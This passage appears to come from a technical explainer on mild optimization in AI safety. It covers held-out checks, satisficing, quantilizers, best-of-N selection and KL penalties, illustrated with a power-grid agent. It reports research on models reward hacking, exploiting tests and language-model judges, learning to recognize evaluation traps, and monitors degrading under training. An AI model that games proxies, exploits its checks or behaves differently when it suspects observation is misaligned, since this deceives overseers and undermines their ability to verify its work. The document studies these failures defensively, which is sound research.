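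Late detection does much more damage when a harm is irreversible, although irreversibility does not make the harm harder to detect. A utility that discovers a billing error after a year can refund the money, but if it discovers only then that a plan has been destroying transformers that take years to replace, it can only prevent further losses. Wen and colleagues make the related point that visible errors do less damage because people can reject the output once they recognize the problem.

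Getting from conclusion C to catastrophe therefore requires the further premise that some plans within the agent's reach cause large, delayed or diffuse harm that people cannot undo once they notice it. The altered safety thresholds in the grid example fit this description. The experiments on evaluators do not test this premise, because the wrong answers and misjudged criteria they count did no lasting damage.

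### Held-out checks and how they wear out

A *held-out check* is a test whose result developers never use to select plans or train a model. It stays informative because plans have not been selected for passing it. A plan may survive selection because the reviewer can't see its side effects, but that gives no particular reason to expect the held-out check to miss them too. Zhou's comparison with the correct answers was a held-out check, and it showed that accuracy had not risen with the judge's pass rate.

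The check must also detect what the training test misses. In the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, the reference panel confirmed most of the progress made under the strong judge, but it used the same checklists as that judge. Judges comparing whole answers without a checklist preferred the original model. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

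A held-out check can become less reliable when a developer repeatedly acts on its results, because the developer is then selecting for high scores on that check. Suppose 20 versions of a model all have a true success rate of 50%, and the developer tests each on the same 100 held-out tasks. If their errors are independent, the best version will score about 59% on average. A developer who picks that version and reports its score will overstate its success rate, which is an example of the optimizer's curse. The same version would score about 50% on a fresh set of tasks.

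A check used only to reject models stays useful longer, but earlier failures can make a later pass weaker evidence of alignment. One reader of *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* objected that alignment methods may work or fail together. Suppose there is an even chance that 20% of the methods on the developer's list work or that none of them do. If the first model passes the test, it has a 50% chance of being aligned, as before. If ten models fail and the eleventh passes, it has only about a 19% chance of being aligned, even though the test is just as accurate, because the failures suggest that none of the methods work.

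The problem is worse when developers use each failure to decide what to change. They may fix the underlying fault or find a change that affects only the test, and a passing result doesn't show which they did. The same problem occurs to some extent when people tune an ordinary machine-learning system with a validation set, which consists of examples kept out of training. The post acknowledges this but considers it much milder than training on the examples directly.

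Developers can also accidentally expose a held-out check to training. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT is chain of thought, a model's written reasoning) warns that training examples may resemble the traps developers set to see how a model behaves when it thinks nobody is watching. The model may then learn to recognize the traps, and its good behavior in them would no longer indicate how it behaves elsewhere.

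Keeping a check out of training might not be enough to keep it accurate. *Held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* reports preliminary experiments in which training against one kind of monitor sometimes made a different one, left out of training, less accurate. It recommends that developers rely on a held-out check only if they have evidence or a theoretical reason to think it will stay accurate through training. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* is somewhat more optimistic about training on measures of good behavior if they are strong and varied enough, but it also recommends reserving some for evaluation. Each measure developers use in training leaves them one fewer independent way to find out what the training did.

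## Satisficing and quantilizing: choosing plans that are good enough

Since no check catches everything, developers can also search less hard for plans that pass. *Mild optimization* means pursuing a goal while deliberately stopping short of the highest-scoring plan. Developers hope that an ordinary plan that works fairly well will do less unmeasured damage than the top plan from an exhaustive search. Accepting any plan that scores well enough is the most obvious way to do this, but it doesn't provide that protection.

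### Why a threshold is not enough

*Satisficing* means accepting any plan that scores above a threshold. A standard example is an AI asked to paint one car pink. Its designers might first cap the goal by giving the AI a score of 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so that extra pink cars don't raise the score. But as with other pass-or-fail checks, an AI that maximizes its expected score could keep making success slightly more certain, for example by buying spare paint and guarding the car.

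A satisficer would instead accept any plan with, say, at least a 95% chance of success. It has no reason to seek a higher chance, but nothing stops it from doing so. Using an ordinary spray gun and taking over the paint factory are both acceptable, and the rule doesn't specify which to choose. Building a second AI that maximizes the chance of a pink car is also acceptable, and might take less effort than painting the car. A satisficer's choice therefore depends on the order in which it considers its options.

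### Taylor's quantilizer

In a 2016 workshop paper, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a rule for choosing among the good plans. A *quantilizer* picks at random from the best fraction *q* of the base distribution, so a 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10%. Within that fraction, plans that are more common in the base distribution are proportionally more likely to be picked. If *q* is 1, the quantilizer imitates the base distribution, and as *q* approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer over the plans that the base distribution contains.

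Suppose 1% of the plans in the grid agent's base distribution loosen the safety thresholds, 4% replace worn equipment, and the rest prevent fewer outages than either. A maximizer always loosens the thresholds, because that gives the best score. A 0.05-quantilizer picks from these two kinds of plan, so it replaces equipment 80% of the time. It still loosens the thresholds 20% of the time, which is 20 times the rate in the base distribution.

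This factor of 1/*q* is the most that any plan can gain. Write *D*(*a*) for the chance of plan *a* in the base distribution and *Q*(*a*) for its chance under the quantilizer. Plans below the cutoff have no chance of being picked. The plans above it make up a fraction *q* of the base distribution, so dividing their chances by *q* makes them sum to one. A plan that straddles the cutoff gets only part of its share. For every plan, then:

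*Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*)/*q*

Now give each plan an unmeasured cost, which can be any number that is zero or more. Multiplying both sides by the cost and adding up over all plans gives:

expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × expected cost under the base distribution

The proof doesn't require knowing which plans are harmful or why. If one plan in a million in the base distribution causes a catastrophe, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.001 has at most a one in a thousand chance of causing one each time it chooses a plan. That may still be too high, because an agent that made 1,000 independent choices at this rate would have about a 63% chance of causing at least one catastrophe, compared with about 0.1% if it sampled from the base distribution.

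MIRI's *New paper*, which announced Taylor's work, notes that quantilizing is optimal among strategies that limit harm in this way. Suppose a developer wants the expected harm to be at most ten times that of the base distribution but doesn't know which plans cause the harm. Then no plan can become more than ten times as likely, since that one plan might cause all the harm. To get the highest expected score within this limit, the developer gives the highest-scoring plan ten times its base probability, then does the same for the next best, and continues until the probabilities add up to one. The result is a 0.1-quantilizer. A developer who knows something about the harms can do better, for instance by first screening out plans known to be harmful.

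Combining imitation with optimization does not necessarily give the same protection. Many methods score each plan on both its results and its resemblance to human behavior, then choose the plan with the highest total. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out that such a method may always choose the same plan, however rarely humans would choose it. When plans vary continuously, the probability that a human would choose any exact plan is zero, so the possible loss has no limit.

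### Sampling until a plan passes

A developer who samples plans until one passes a check is already quantilizing, with *q* equal to the pass rate. If half of all plans pass, each passing plan becomes twice as likely as before, and failing plans are never chosen. For graded scores, a commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* describes an equivalent procedure that uses a sample to estimate the score marking the top fraction *q*, then draws new plans until one beats that score.

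We can apply the bound to the earlier example of 10,000 plans, of which 1% use a harmful shortcut. On the easy task, 50.4% of plans pass, so at most 1%/0.504, or about 2%, of the passing plans can be harmful. The actual share was 1.8%. On the hard task, only about 0.4% of plans pass, so the same calculation gives a limit of about 250%, which guarantees nothing because a share can't exceed 100%. The actual share was 75%.

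The guarantee is useful only when harmful plans are much rarer than successful ones. If one plan in 100,000 were harmful instead of one in 100, the bound on the hard task would be about 1%. Designers can also raise the pass rate by making honest success easier, for example by giving the grid agent the spare parts and repair crews it needs.

Limiting the number of attempts restores a different kind of guarantee. If the developer gives up after ten draws, the chance of adopting a harmful plan is at most ten times 1%, or 10%, on any task. On the hard task, that chance would be about 3%, but the developer would have no working plan about 96% of the time.

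Training on the plans that pass and then sampling again weakens the guarantee, because each round quantilizes a distribution that earlier rounds have already shifted. In the earlier example of repeated training, shortcuts grew from 1% of attempts to 53% in eight rounds, even though at least half of all attempts passed in each round. The guarantee limits shortcuts to about 2% of attempts after the first round. But multiplying the factors for all eight rounds gives a bound above 100%, so eight mild rounds together leave no limit on shortcuts.

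### Choosing how hard to select

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes *q* as a knob that raises both performance and risk as a developer turns it, until the system fails. Suppose, for example, that plans in the base distribution have an average unmeasured loss of 0.1, in the same units as the score. The guaranteed true value is then the quantilizer's average score minus 0.1/*q*, the largest loss that the bound allows.

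| *q* | Average score | Largest expected loss | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 0.1 | 8.0 | 1 | 7.0 |
| 0.01 | 9.0 | 10 | −1.0 |
| 0.001 | 9.5 | 100 | −90.5 |

Moderate selection gives the best guarantee here because plans in the top 10% are fairly common and score much higher than average. If they scored only slightly above average, imitation would give the best guarantee. If every high-scoring plan were harmful, no value of *q* would help much, and the developer would need a better way to score plans.

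In practice, the developer doesn't know the average unmeasured loss. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studied quantilizing agents whose rewards could be wrong and took the cutoff as given. It left open whether an agent could adjust the cutoff as it learned about its environment.

### Best-of-*N* and its safer relatives

Keeping the best of *N* attempts has a similar bound. A plan can be chosen only if it is drawn, and the chance of drawing it at least once in *N* attempts is at most *N* times its base chance. The best of 1,000 attempts therefore has the same limit on rare catastrophes as a quantilizer with *q* = 0.001. But drawing more attempts to find better plans weakens this bound, whereas extra samples only make a quantilizer's cutoff more accurate. Choosing at random from the top 100 of 1,000 plans is about as strong a selection as choosing at random from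 the top 100,000 of a million.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyzed what this means for language models whose answers are ranked by an imperfect reward model. Let *ε* be the reward model's typical error on ordinary answers (the square root of its average squared error). Choosing the best of *N* attempts makes no answer more than *N* times as likely, so the average squared error on the chosen answer is at most *Nε*², and the average error is at most *ε*√*N*. If *ε* is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, this limit is 0.2 for 16 attempts. For 400 attempts it is 1, the full length of the scale, so it guarantees nothing. Huang and colleagues prove that in some cases the loss grows with √*N*, apart from logarithmic factors.

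Their alternative is close to a quantilizer. It rejects answers that score below a cutoff, but favors each remaining answer in proportion to how far it exceeds the cutoff. A separate setting limits how much more likely any answer can become, however many the developer samples. On a set of grade-school math problems, best-of-*N*'s accuracy rose and then fell as *N* grew, whereas the new method's accuracy rose and then leveled off. The developer still has to tune the limit, and the best value depends on the reward model's error, which may be unknown.

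*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) keeps best-of-*N* but subtracts a penalty from the score of any answer that is unlike the model's typical ones. This works if the penalty is large enough to cancel the reward model's errors on strange answers but small enough that good answers still score highest. Unlike Taylor's bound, it requires a way to recognize strange answers.

These methods make quantilizing look more practical than its reputation suggests. The reference entry *Quantilization* describes it as more a theoretical tool than a design someone could build. Language models have made it easy to sample from a base distribution, at least for short tasks, but finding one that is safe enough remains difficult.

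### Carey's experiments and theorems

Carey ran an early experimental test in three simple simulated environments. In each, the score that the agent received differed from the true measure of performance:

- **Mountain Car.** The aim was to drive a car out of a valley to a finish line quickly, but the score rewarded being far to the right.
- **Hopper.** The aim was for a simulated robot to stay up and move forward, but the score rewarded leaning forward.
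- **Video Pinball.** The aim was a high game score without a particular trick, in which the player traps the ball between two bumpers and collects points indefinitely. The score did not penalize the trick.

The base distribution came from recordings of human players: 901 for Mountain Car, 3,835 for Hopper and 380 for Video Pinball. Carey trained the quantilizers to imitate only the highest-scoring recordings, and compared them with an agent that imitated all the recordings and with agents trained to maximize the score.

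In all three environments, the maximizing agents exploited the score and did badly on the true measure, and the quantilizers beat them. In Hopper, the quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 also did much better than the imitator, but those with larger *q* gained little. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator.

Taylor's guarantee applied only in Video Pinball, where choosing a smaller *q* did not clearly raise the score. This may be because there were too few examples. The top 1% of 380 recordings is about four games, compared with about 38 recordings in Hopper. The theory assumes that a quantilizer can sample exactly from the base distribution, but Carey's agents had to learn that distribution from a limited number of demonstrations. The experiments show that staying close to human behavior can prevent an agent from exploiting a score, but they offer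 only weak evidence that quantilizing is better than copying people.

Carey also worked out when the guarantee fails. In this analysis, true performance is the score plus an unmeasured part, and the demonstrations have an average unmeasured part no lower than −*k*. The best strategy depends on how good or bad the unmeasured part can be:

| Unmeasured part of performance | Strategy with the best guarantee |
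|---|---|
| Has an upper limit but can be arbitrarily bad | Quantilizing |
| Can be arbitrarily good but has a lower limit | Maximizing or imitating, depending on the case |
| Has no limit in either direction | Imitating |

The upper limit matters because large benefits in the base distribution can hide large harms. Suppose half of all ordinary maintenance schedules happen to prevent a serious accident and the other half cause one, so that on average they make no difference. If the harmful half have slightly better outage scores, a 0.5-quantilizer chooses only from that half, and the benefits no longer balance the accidents. Taylor's bound still holds, but it is useless here because the harms alone were large in the base distribution. MIRI's announcement lists this as a known weakness.

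### Extraordinary plans made of ordinary steps

The announcement mentions another weakness, which appears when an agent quantilizes many times in a row. Ordinary choices can then add up to an unusual sequence. Suppose engineers adjust a safety threshold 20 times a year, and each time are equally likely to raise it by 1% or lower it by about the same amount. Higher settings mean fewer outages, so an agent that picks from the top half of these options raises the threshold every time. After 20 steps, the threshold is about 22% higher. The engineers would make 20 increases in a row in only about one year in a million.

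At each step, the agent was at most twice as likely as an engineer to choose any given option. Over the whole sequence, these factors of two multiply to 2²⁰, or about a million. If the agent had instead quantilized over complete yearly sequences with *q* = 0.5, it would have produced this sequence at most about twice in a million years.

Quantilizing over whole plans is safer but can be impractical, because the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of steps. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* partly solves this problem for Markov decision processes (MDPs), a standard mathematical model of decisions made in stages. Its algorithm has a running time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, but it assumes that the harm from each step is independent of the harm from other steps. That assumption fails for the threshold, where individually harmless increases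 add up to a dangerous total.

The same problem applies to long software tasks. A reviewer who finds each edit typical of a human programmer still knows little about whether a human would have made all of them together. Reviewing the finished change as a whole would be more informative, though a year of changes can also have a combined effect that no single review would reveal.

### Where a safe base distribution could come from

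Taylor suggested weighting actions by how likely a human would be to take them. *Explained simply quantilizers* describes one way to do this: ask many people to solve a task, then train an AI to generate the kinds of solution they propose. Bizarre plans are rare in a base distribution like this, even when they score well. MIRI's example of such a plan is an AI reducing cancer rates by giving people some other terminal illness first.

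This is also Taylor's answer to the problem of a satisficer that builds a maximizer. If people would hand the task to a maximizer only once in a million attempts, a 0.01-quantilizer would do so at most once in 10,000. The protection is weaker where people routinely delegate to maximizers, as a grid engineer may do by running a program that searches for the lowest-cost schedule. Demski and Garrabrant add that there is no particular reason for the systems a quantilizer builds to be quantilizers too.

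A quantilizer with a uniform base distribution, which treats all possible plans as equally likely, would not be safe. The results in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) cover such quantilizers. Under most goals they might have, these quantilizers tend to favor options that keep more outcomes within reach, which is one formal sense of seeking power.

Learning from people is better but introduces errors. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) analyzes an imitator that can sometimes ask a human demonstrator what to do. It proves that, under certain conditions, events that are extremely unlikely when the demonstrator acts remain unlikely when the imitator does. This matters because a quantilizer can multiply the imitator's errors about rare events. If people cause a certain disaster once in a million attempts but an imperfect imitator does so once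 in 10,000, a quantilizer based on that imitator with *q* = 0.001 could cause it in up to one attempt in ten.

A model already trained on checked success may be a poor base distribution. In experiments by Beigi and colleagues, about 40% of one model's attempts came to exploit flaws in its tests. Sampling from that model until an attempt passed would give no useful protection, however often its attempts passed. The developer would need to sample from an earlier version, which might succeed too rarely for the bound to help.

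There is also a more general objection to quantilizing. A *q*-quantilizer performs about as well as a perfect maximizer that can output only log₂(1/*q*) bits. For example, a maximizer can use 10 bits to identify the best plan on a fixed list of 1,024 drawn at random from the base distribution, and that plan will typically be around the top 0.1%. Some researchers had already considered controlling a powerful AI by restricting its output and found the idea unsatisfactory, so quantilizing might seem no better.

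The comparison shows that a small *q* allows a lot of optimization, but the danger depends on the options available. Using ten bits of optimization to pick from 1,024 repair plans written by engineers can at worst produce the most harmful of those plans, while using the same ten bits to pick from arbitrary computer programs could start something no engineer would have written. The objection is strongest when the base distribution includes short instructions with enormous effects, such as launching a powerful program that already exists.

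A safe base distribution also makes brilliant plans rare. If only one human research plan in a billion would cure a disease, a quantilizer needs a *q* of around one in a billion to find it reliably, which makes the bound on harm too loose to be useful. Marklund and colleagues likewise describe reducing risk without giving up capability as an open problem. Quantilizing is therefore best suited to tasks people already do fairly well, where a plan better than nine-tenths of human attempts would be enough.

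### Aiming for a target instead of a maximum

In an aspiration-based design, the agent tries to make the expected value of some quantity equal a target, called the aspiration, instead of maximizing a score. If the target is an average of 20 outages a year, a satisficer would also accept an average of five, but this agent would treat that as missing the target.

In the simplest version, the agent first calculates the lowest and highest expected totals it could achieve. At each step, it picks one action that would put the expected total at or below the target and another that would put it at or above. It then chooses between them at random, with odds that make the expected total equal the target, and sets a new target for the next step based on where it has ended up. If the agent's model of the world is accurate and the original target lies between the lowest and highest expected totals, this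 procedure provably hits the target on average.

Hitting a target on average doesn't rule out extreme actions. An agent told to restore the earlier global average temperature could meet its target by choosing at random between an ice age and runaway warming. In the earlier list of plans for the grid agent, replacing worn equipment leads to 20 outages a year, loosening the thresholds leads to 5, and changing nothing leads to 30. The agent could average 20 outages either by replacing equipment or by loosening the thresholds with 40% probability and otherwise changing nothing.

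Many policies can usually meet a target, while very few achieve a maximum. An agent with a target can therefore prefer policies that vary less, change less of the environment or avoid unfamiliar behavior. In the grid example, a preference for predictable results would favor replacing the equipment. But these safety criteria are also proxies, and an agent that searched hard for the best safety score could exploit their flaws. The designs also require a hand-written decision procedure, separate from the agent's learned model of the world. This excludes systems in which one trained network both models the world and makes decisions, as in current language models.

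### Adding a penalty on impact

An *impact penalty* lowers a plan's score according to how much the plan changes the world compared with doing nothing. It is meant to enforce a frame condition without listing everything that should stay the same. Mild optimization instead limits how hard the agent searches, and each method can compensate for some of the other's failures.

A maximizer with an impact penalty would search hard for ways to lower its measured impact. An AI that painted the car pink and then tried to reduce its remaining effects to zero might prevent the owner from telling anyone about the new color. Suppose the grid agent's penalty counts how many settings a plan changes. The agent could then change one master setting that scales every safety threshold at once. If engineers would propose this change only once in 10,000 plans, a 0.1-quantilizer would choose it at most once in 1,000,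 even though the flawed penalty barely lowers its score.

Conversely, mild optimization without an impact penalty can still select plans with large side effects. Some of these plans take little effort and appear often in the base distribution, such as restarting a whole control system to fix one faulty display. A quantilizer that ranks plans only by whether the display works would not rank the restart lower for its other effects. An impact penalty would move the restart down the ranking, perhaps below the cutoff.

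An impact penalty also discourages changes that people want. Rebuilding an unsafe substation changes far more than patching it, so a strong penalty would favor the patch. Taylor suggested limiting impact only within a chosen domain, which would still allow the quantilizer to have large effects elsewhere. The utility might limit how much the agent can alter protective equipment but leave it free to reorganize maintenance schedules. The utility would then have to decide in advance which parts of the grid need protecting, and the agent's effects on everything else would depend on the base distribution and the choice of *q*.

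## Limiting how far training moves a model: KL penalties and early stopping

Developers who train a model for a high score usually keep optimization mild by limiting how far the model moves from its starting point. They can add a KL penalty on that distance or stop training early. If they select outputs without training, they can limit *n* in best-of-*n*. Limiting *n* also caps how much more likely any single plan can become, like a quantilizer, whereas a KL penalty or early stopping limits only the overall change.

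### The penalized objective

Write π₀ for the starting model and π for the model in training. The usual measure of distance between them is the KL divergence:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(*y*) × ln(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*))

The sum runs over all possible outputs *y*. For each output, the logarithm measures how many times more likely training has made it, and the sum averages this over what the trained model produces. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one bit is about 0.69 nats. Training then looks for the model that maximizes:

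E[*U*] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here E[*U*] is the average proxy score, and β is the amount subtracted for each nat of KL divergence. If β is 0.1, a change that adds 5 nats has to raise the average score by more than 0.5 to be worthwhile. Developers often adjust β during training to keep the KL near a target. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that without the penalty, a model may exploit errors in the learned score it maximizes. To calculate the penalty, the software compares the two models' log-probabilities for each token (a word or part of one). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that developers traditionally subtract the penalty from the reward, but GRPO adds it to the training loss.

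The ideal solution multiplies each output's starting probability by exp(*U*/β), then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose 1% of the grid agent's plans loosen the safety thresholds, with a score of 3 and a true value of −1. Another 4% replace worn equipment, with a score and a true value of 2. All other plans have a score and a true value of zero.

| β | KL in nats | Loosen thresholds | Replace equipment | Average score | Average true value |
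|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 1% | 4% | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 4% | 10% | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 14% | 20% | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 2.6 | 56% | 30% | 2.30 | 0.05 |
| 0.25 | 4.3 | 93% | 7% | 2.93 | −0.79 |

As the penalty weakens, the score keeps rising, but the true value peaks and then falls. Good plans are more common at the start, so they account for most of the early gains. The harmful plan takes over later because it scores slightly higher.

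Early stopping needs no penalty. The developer saves copies of the model during training and keeps one from before the decline. For best-of-*n*, the KL divergence is at most about ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 1.8 nats for *n* = 16 and 5.9 nats for *n* = 1,000.

### The curve that rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this curve for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human ratings would have been expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models on most of these pairs. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

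The gold score rose and then fell, both with best-of-*n* and with reinforcement learning. If *d* is the square root of the KL, these formulas fit the results:

- **Best-of-*n*:** gold score = *d*(*a* − *bd*)
- **Reinforcement learning:** gold score = *d*(*a* − *b* ln *d*)

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the method and the reward model. Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*) and returns to its starting level when KL reaches four times its value at the peak. Gao and colleagues proposed this formula after seeing results up to *n* = 1,000, then confirmed its predictions up to *n* = 60,000.

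Larger proxies trained on more data gave better gold scores. The gold score did not peak earlier when the optimized model was larger, although one might expect a more capable model to exploit the proxy sooner. That comparison covered only two model sizes, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, and one kind of task.

The experiments also showed the limits of KL as a measure of how far training has moved a model. Reinforcement learning increased KL far more than best-of-*n* did for a similar change in scores, so a KL limit that is safe for one method may not be safe for another. Some changes to a model increase KL without affecting either score, while a well-aimed change that adds little KL can greatly alter the model's behavior.

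The explicit KL penalty did not improve the best gold score available at a given KL distance from the starting model. It only made training settle earlier, much as early stopping would. It also widened the gap between proxy and gold scores at the same distance. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend heavily on their training settings.

### Choosing the stopping point

More recent work asks how the best distance depends on the data behind the proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the true values of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution. A reward model trained on *M* comparisons can identify an answer about as good as the best of *M* draws, at most. A model with a KL budget of *K* nats can do about as well as choosing the best of e^*K* draws. The smaller of these limits determines the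 possible improvement, which grows roughly as:

√min(log *M*, *K*)

The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the amount of data, so a thousand times as many comparisons justify only about 7 more nats. A smaller budget leaves some of what the reward model has learned unused, and a larger one risks optimizing the reward model's errors.

They tested how the peak gold score depends on the amount of data, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of up to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score. The plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the experiment barely distinguishes the two. Direct proportion to the number of comparisons explained only 57%, which rules it out.

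This rule helps with planning, but Aouad and colleagues used the gold score to find each peak, and a developer does not have that score. The gold model also supplied the proxy's training labels, so a harm it could not detect would be missing from both the proxy and the gold-score curve.

A record of pass rates during training does not show when to stop. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automated check such as a unit test or an answer key supplies the reward. They assume that the check accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. Suppose that the pass rate rises during training from 50% to 70% and then to 80%, while the share of wrong answers among passes rises from 10% to 30% and then to 45%. The share of all answers that are correct then goes from 45% to 49% and down to 44%. The developer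 should stop at the second point, but the pass rate keeps rising after it.

Moya and colleagues prove that no monitor can detect such errors from the training record alone, even if it includes every prompt, answer, reward and model update, because the record would look the same if all the accepted answers were correct. No adjustment based only on this record, including a KL penalty, can guarantee fewer accepted errors without risking correct answers. These are worst-case results for a monitor with no other information about correctness. A developer who reads some of the answers, or understands what the tests omit, can do better. In their experiments, Moya and colleagues used audits of some accepted answers to correct the direction of training, which reduced accepted errors and increased correct answers.

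### Whether current training still uses the penalty

Teams that publish their methods differ in how strong a KL penalty they use, and some use none. The training method GRPO originally included one, and *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* gives 0.04 as a common weight for verifiable rewards. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was trained with a weight of 0.001, and DAPO, a popular successor to GRPO, has no KL penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports that the teams behind GLM-4.5 and Olmo also dropped the penalty for rewards based on fixed rules. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the best strength differs between domains, and that a weak penalty or none can work better in mathematics.

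Some developers keep a KL term for stability rather than safety. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that GRPO's errors grew during training without the term in runs with sparse rewards. That term compared the model with a recent copy of itself, so it slowed each change without tying the model to its original behavior.

A weight of 0.04 does little to restrict which plan can be optimal. Suppose passing scores 1, failing scores 0, and the penalty applies to the KL over a whole attempt. Switching entirely to a plan with a starting probability of *p* produces a KL of ln(1/*p*) nats. If the model would otherwise always fail, the switch improves the penalized score up to a limit of 25 nats, which allows a plan that the model originally chose once in 72 billion attempts. At a weight of 0.001, the limit is 1,000 nats. Real training may never find such rare plans, but that protection comes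 from the limits of the search rather than from the penalty.

Stronger penalties have also failed to prevent exploitation in experiments. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested KL penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 while training a model against a language-model judge. The model learned to exploit this judge, and evaluation with a stronger judge showed similar exploitation at every weight.

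Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, tested the KL penalty on mathematics problems with verifiable answers. They trained a model until just before its accuracy on a separate competition began to fall, then continued training with different penalty weights. Weights up to 0.1 only delayed the decline, and a weight of 1 prevented it by stopping almost all further learning. Because the reward was correct, the decline came from solutions that did not generalize.

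They attribute part of the failure to the direction in which the penalty measures distance. The penalty is large when the model does things that the starting model rarely did, but much smaller when it stops doing things that the starting model often did. If the starting model makes a backup in half of its plans, the penalty for never making one can be as low as ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Skipping precautions against unmeasured side effects may therefore be one of the changes that the penalty discourages least.

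### Why some optimization can still beat none

The earlier result by Marklund and colleagues, that weak optimization can beat an uninformed policy, is their Theorem 3, which they call Goldilocks' Law. The agent starts with a random choice among the policies that look best to someone who knows nothing about the environment or about what people want. It then maximizes:

λ × expected proxy reward − KL from the starting choice

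λ is the optimization pressure and corresponds to 1/β. The theorem requires some chance that these starting policies differ in true value. If that holds, then for any limit on how many bits about people's preferences the proxy can carry, however small, some proxy within the limit and some pressure above zero make the agent do better, on average, than the best uninformed policy.

A very small λ shifts probability slightly toward policies with higher proxy reward. Expected true value then changes by approximately λ times the covariance between proxy reward and true value under the starting distribution. A proxy that is even slightly informative about these policies can make this covariance positive, in which case the first small step increases expected true value, even if full optimization would be catastrophic.

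The theorem shows that a suitable proxy and pressure exist, but it doesn't give a way to find either, and the improvement might be tiny. It also doesn't cover every proxy that looks sensible. Suppose that, in the table of grid plans, loosening the thresholds had a true value of −10 instead of −1. The covariance would then be negative, and even the mildest training in the table would lower the average true value from −0.02 to about −0.21, so it would be best not to optimize for that score at all.

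Marklund and colleagues describe KL limits and early stopping as two ways of restricting how much an agent learns about its environment. This restriction explains how both methods reduce risk and why they make the agent less capable.

### Large rewards at almost no KL cost

A KL limit restricts the average change in log-probability, so it can allow a rare event to become far more likely. If the starting model causes a disaster in one attempt in a million, a trained model within 1 nat of it could cause the disaster in about 10% of attempts, and one within 10 nats could do so in about 76%. A quantilizer that also moved 10 nats would cause it in at most 2.2% of attempts, because a quantilizer limits how much more likely any plan can become.

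Kwa and colleagues prove a more extreme result for any heavy-tailed score distribution with a finite average (Theorem 1). For any KL limit above zero, however small, and any target, however high, some other distribution stays within the limit and has an average above the target.

The proof works by shifting a little probability to very high scores. Suppose that under the starting model the chance of scoring above *t* is 1/*t*³. A trained model that scores above 1,000 in 1% of attempts raises its average by about 15, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the starting model. One that scores above a million in one attempt in 100,000 gains the same 15 with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. As the high scores get higher, fewer of them are needed for the same gain, and the divergence falls toward zero. If scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same gain would require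 a divergence of at least 112 nats.

By contrast, Theorem 2 shows that a small KL can move the average of a light-tailed quantity only slightly. Theorem 3 extends the first result to language models, which produce text one token at a time and receive a reward that depends on the finished text. If the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed and the true value is light-tailed, a model can get an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no KL and be no more useful than the starting model.

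The conclusion that such a model is merely no more useful depends on the true value being light-tailed. If unmeasured losses are heavy-tailed, Theorem 1 applies to them too, and a model very close to the original could have an enormous expected loss even though it behaves normally in almost every attempt. Catastrophes may well follow this pattern, since one blackout can outweigh years of small problems.

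The theorems show that such models exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues note that the result depends on the training process and cannot occur with a bounded reward. In the reward models they tested, whose scores looked mostly light-tailed, the best input their search found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. Theorem 1, by contrast, describes enormous gains in reward from a very small divergence.

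If errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, weakening the KL penalty instead raises the true value without limit, as with threshold selection. But the errors of real reward models are probably not independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why training on human feedback has worked as well as it has.

### Staying close to an imitator of trusted people

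These results take the starting model as given. Developers usually want the trained model to stay close to people they trust, but a starting model that has learned to predict those people only approximates them. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this difference can undo the protection. If a trusted person would never take some action but the imitator gives it a small probability, an agent can take that action with only a small KL penalty, even though its KL divergence from the person would be infinite.

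Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of how people behave and gives simpler explanations more weight. It shows that once something happens that has never happened in the agent's history, some policy earns nearly the maximum reward while its KL divergence from the imitator is no larger than about the length of a short computer program. The program has to describe the goal, the new event and a technical quantity needed in the search for a good policy.

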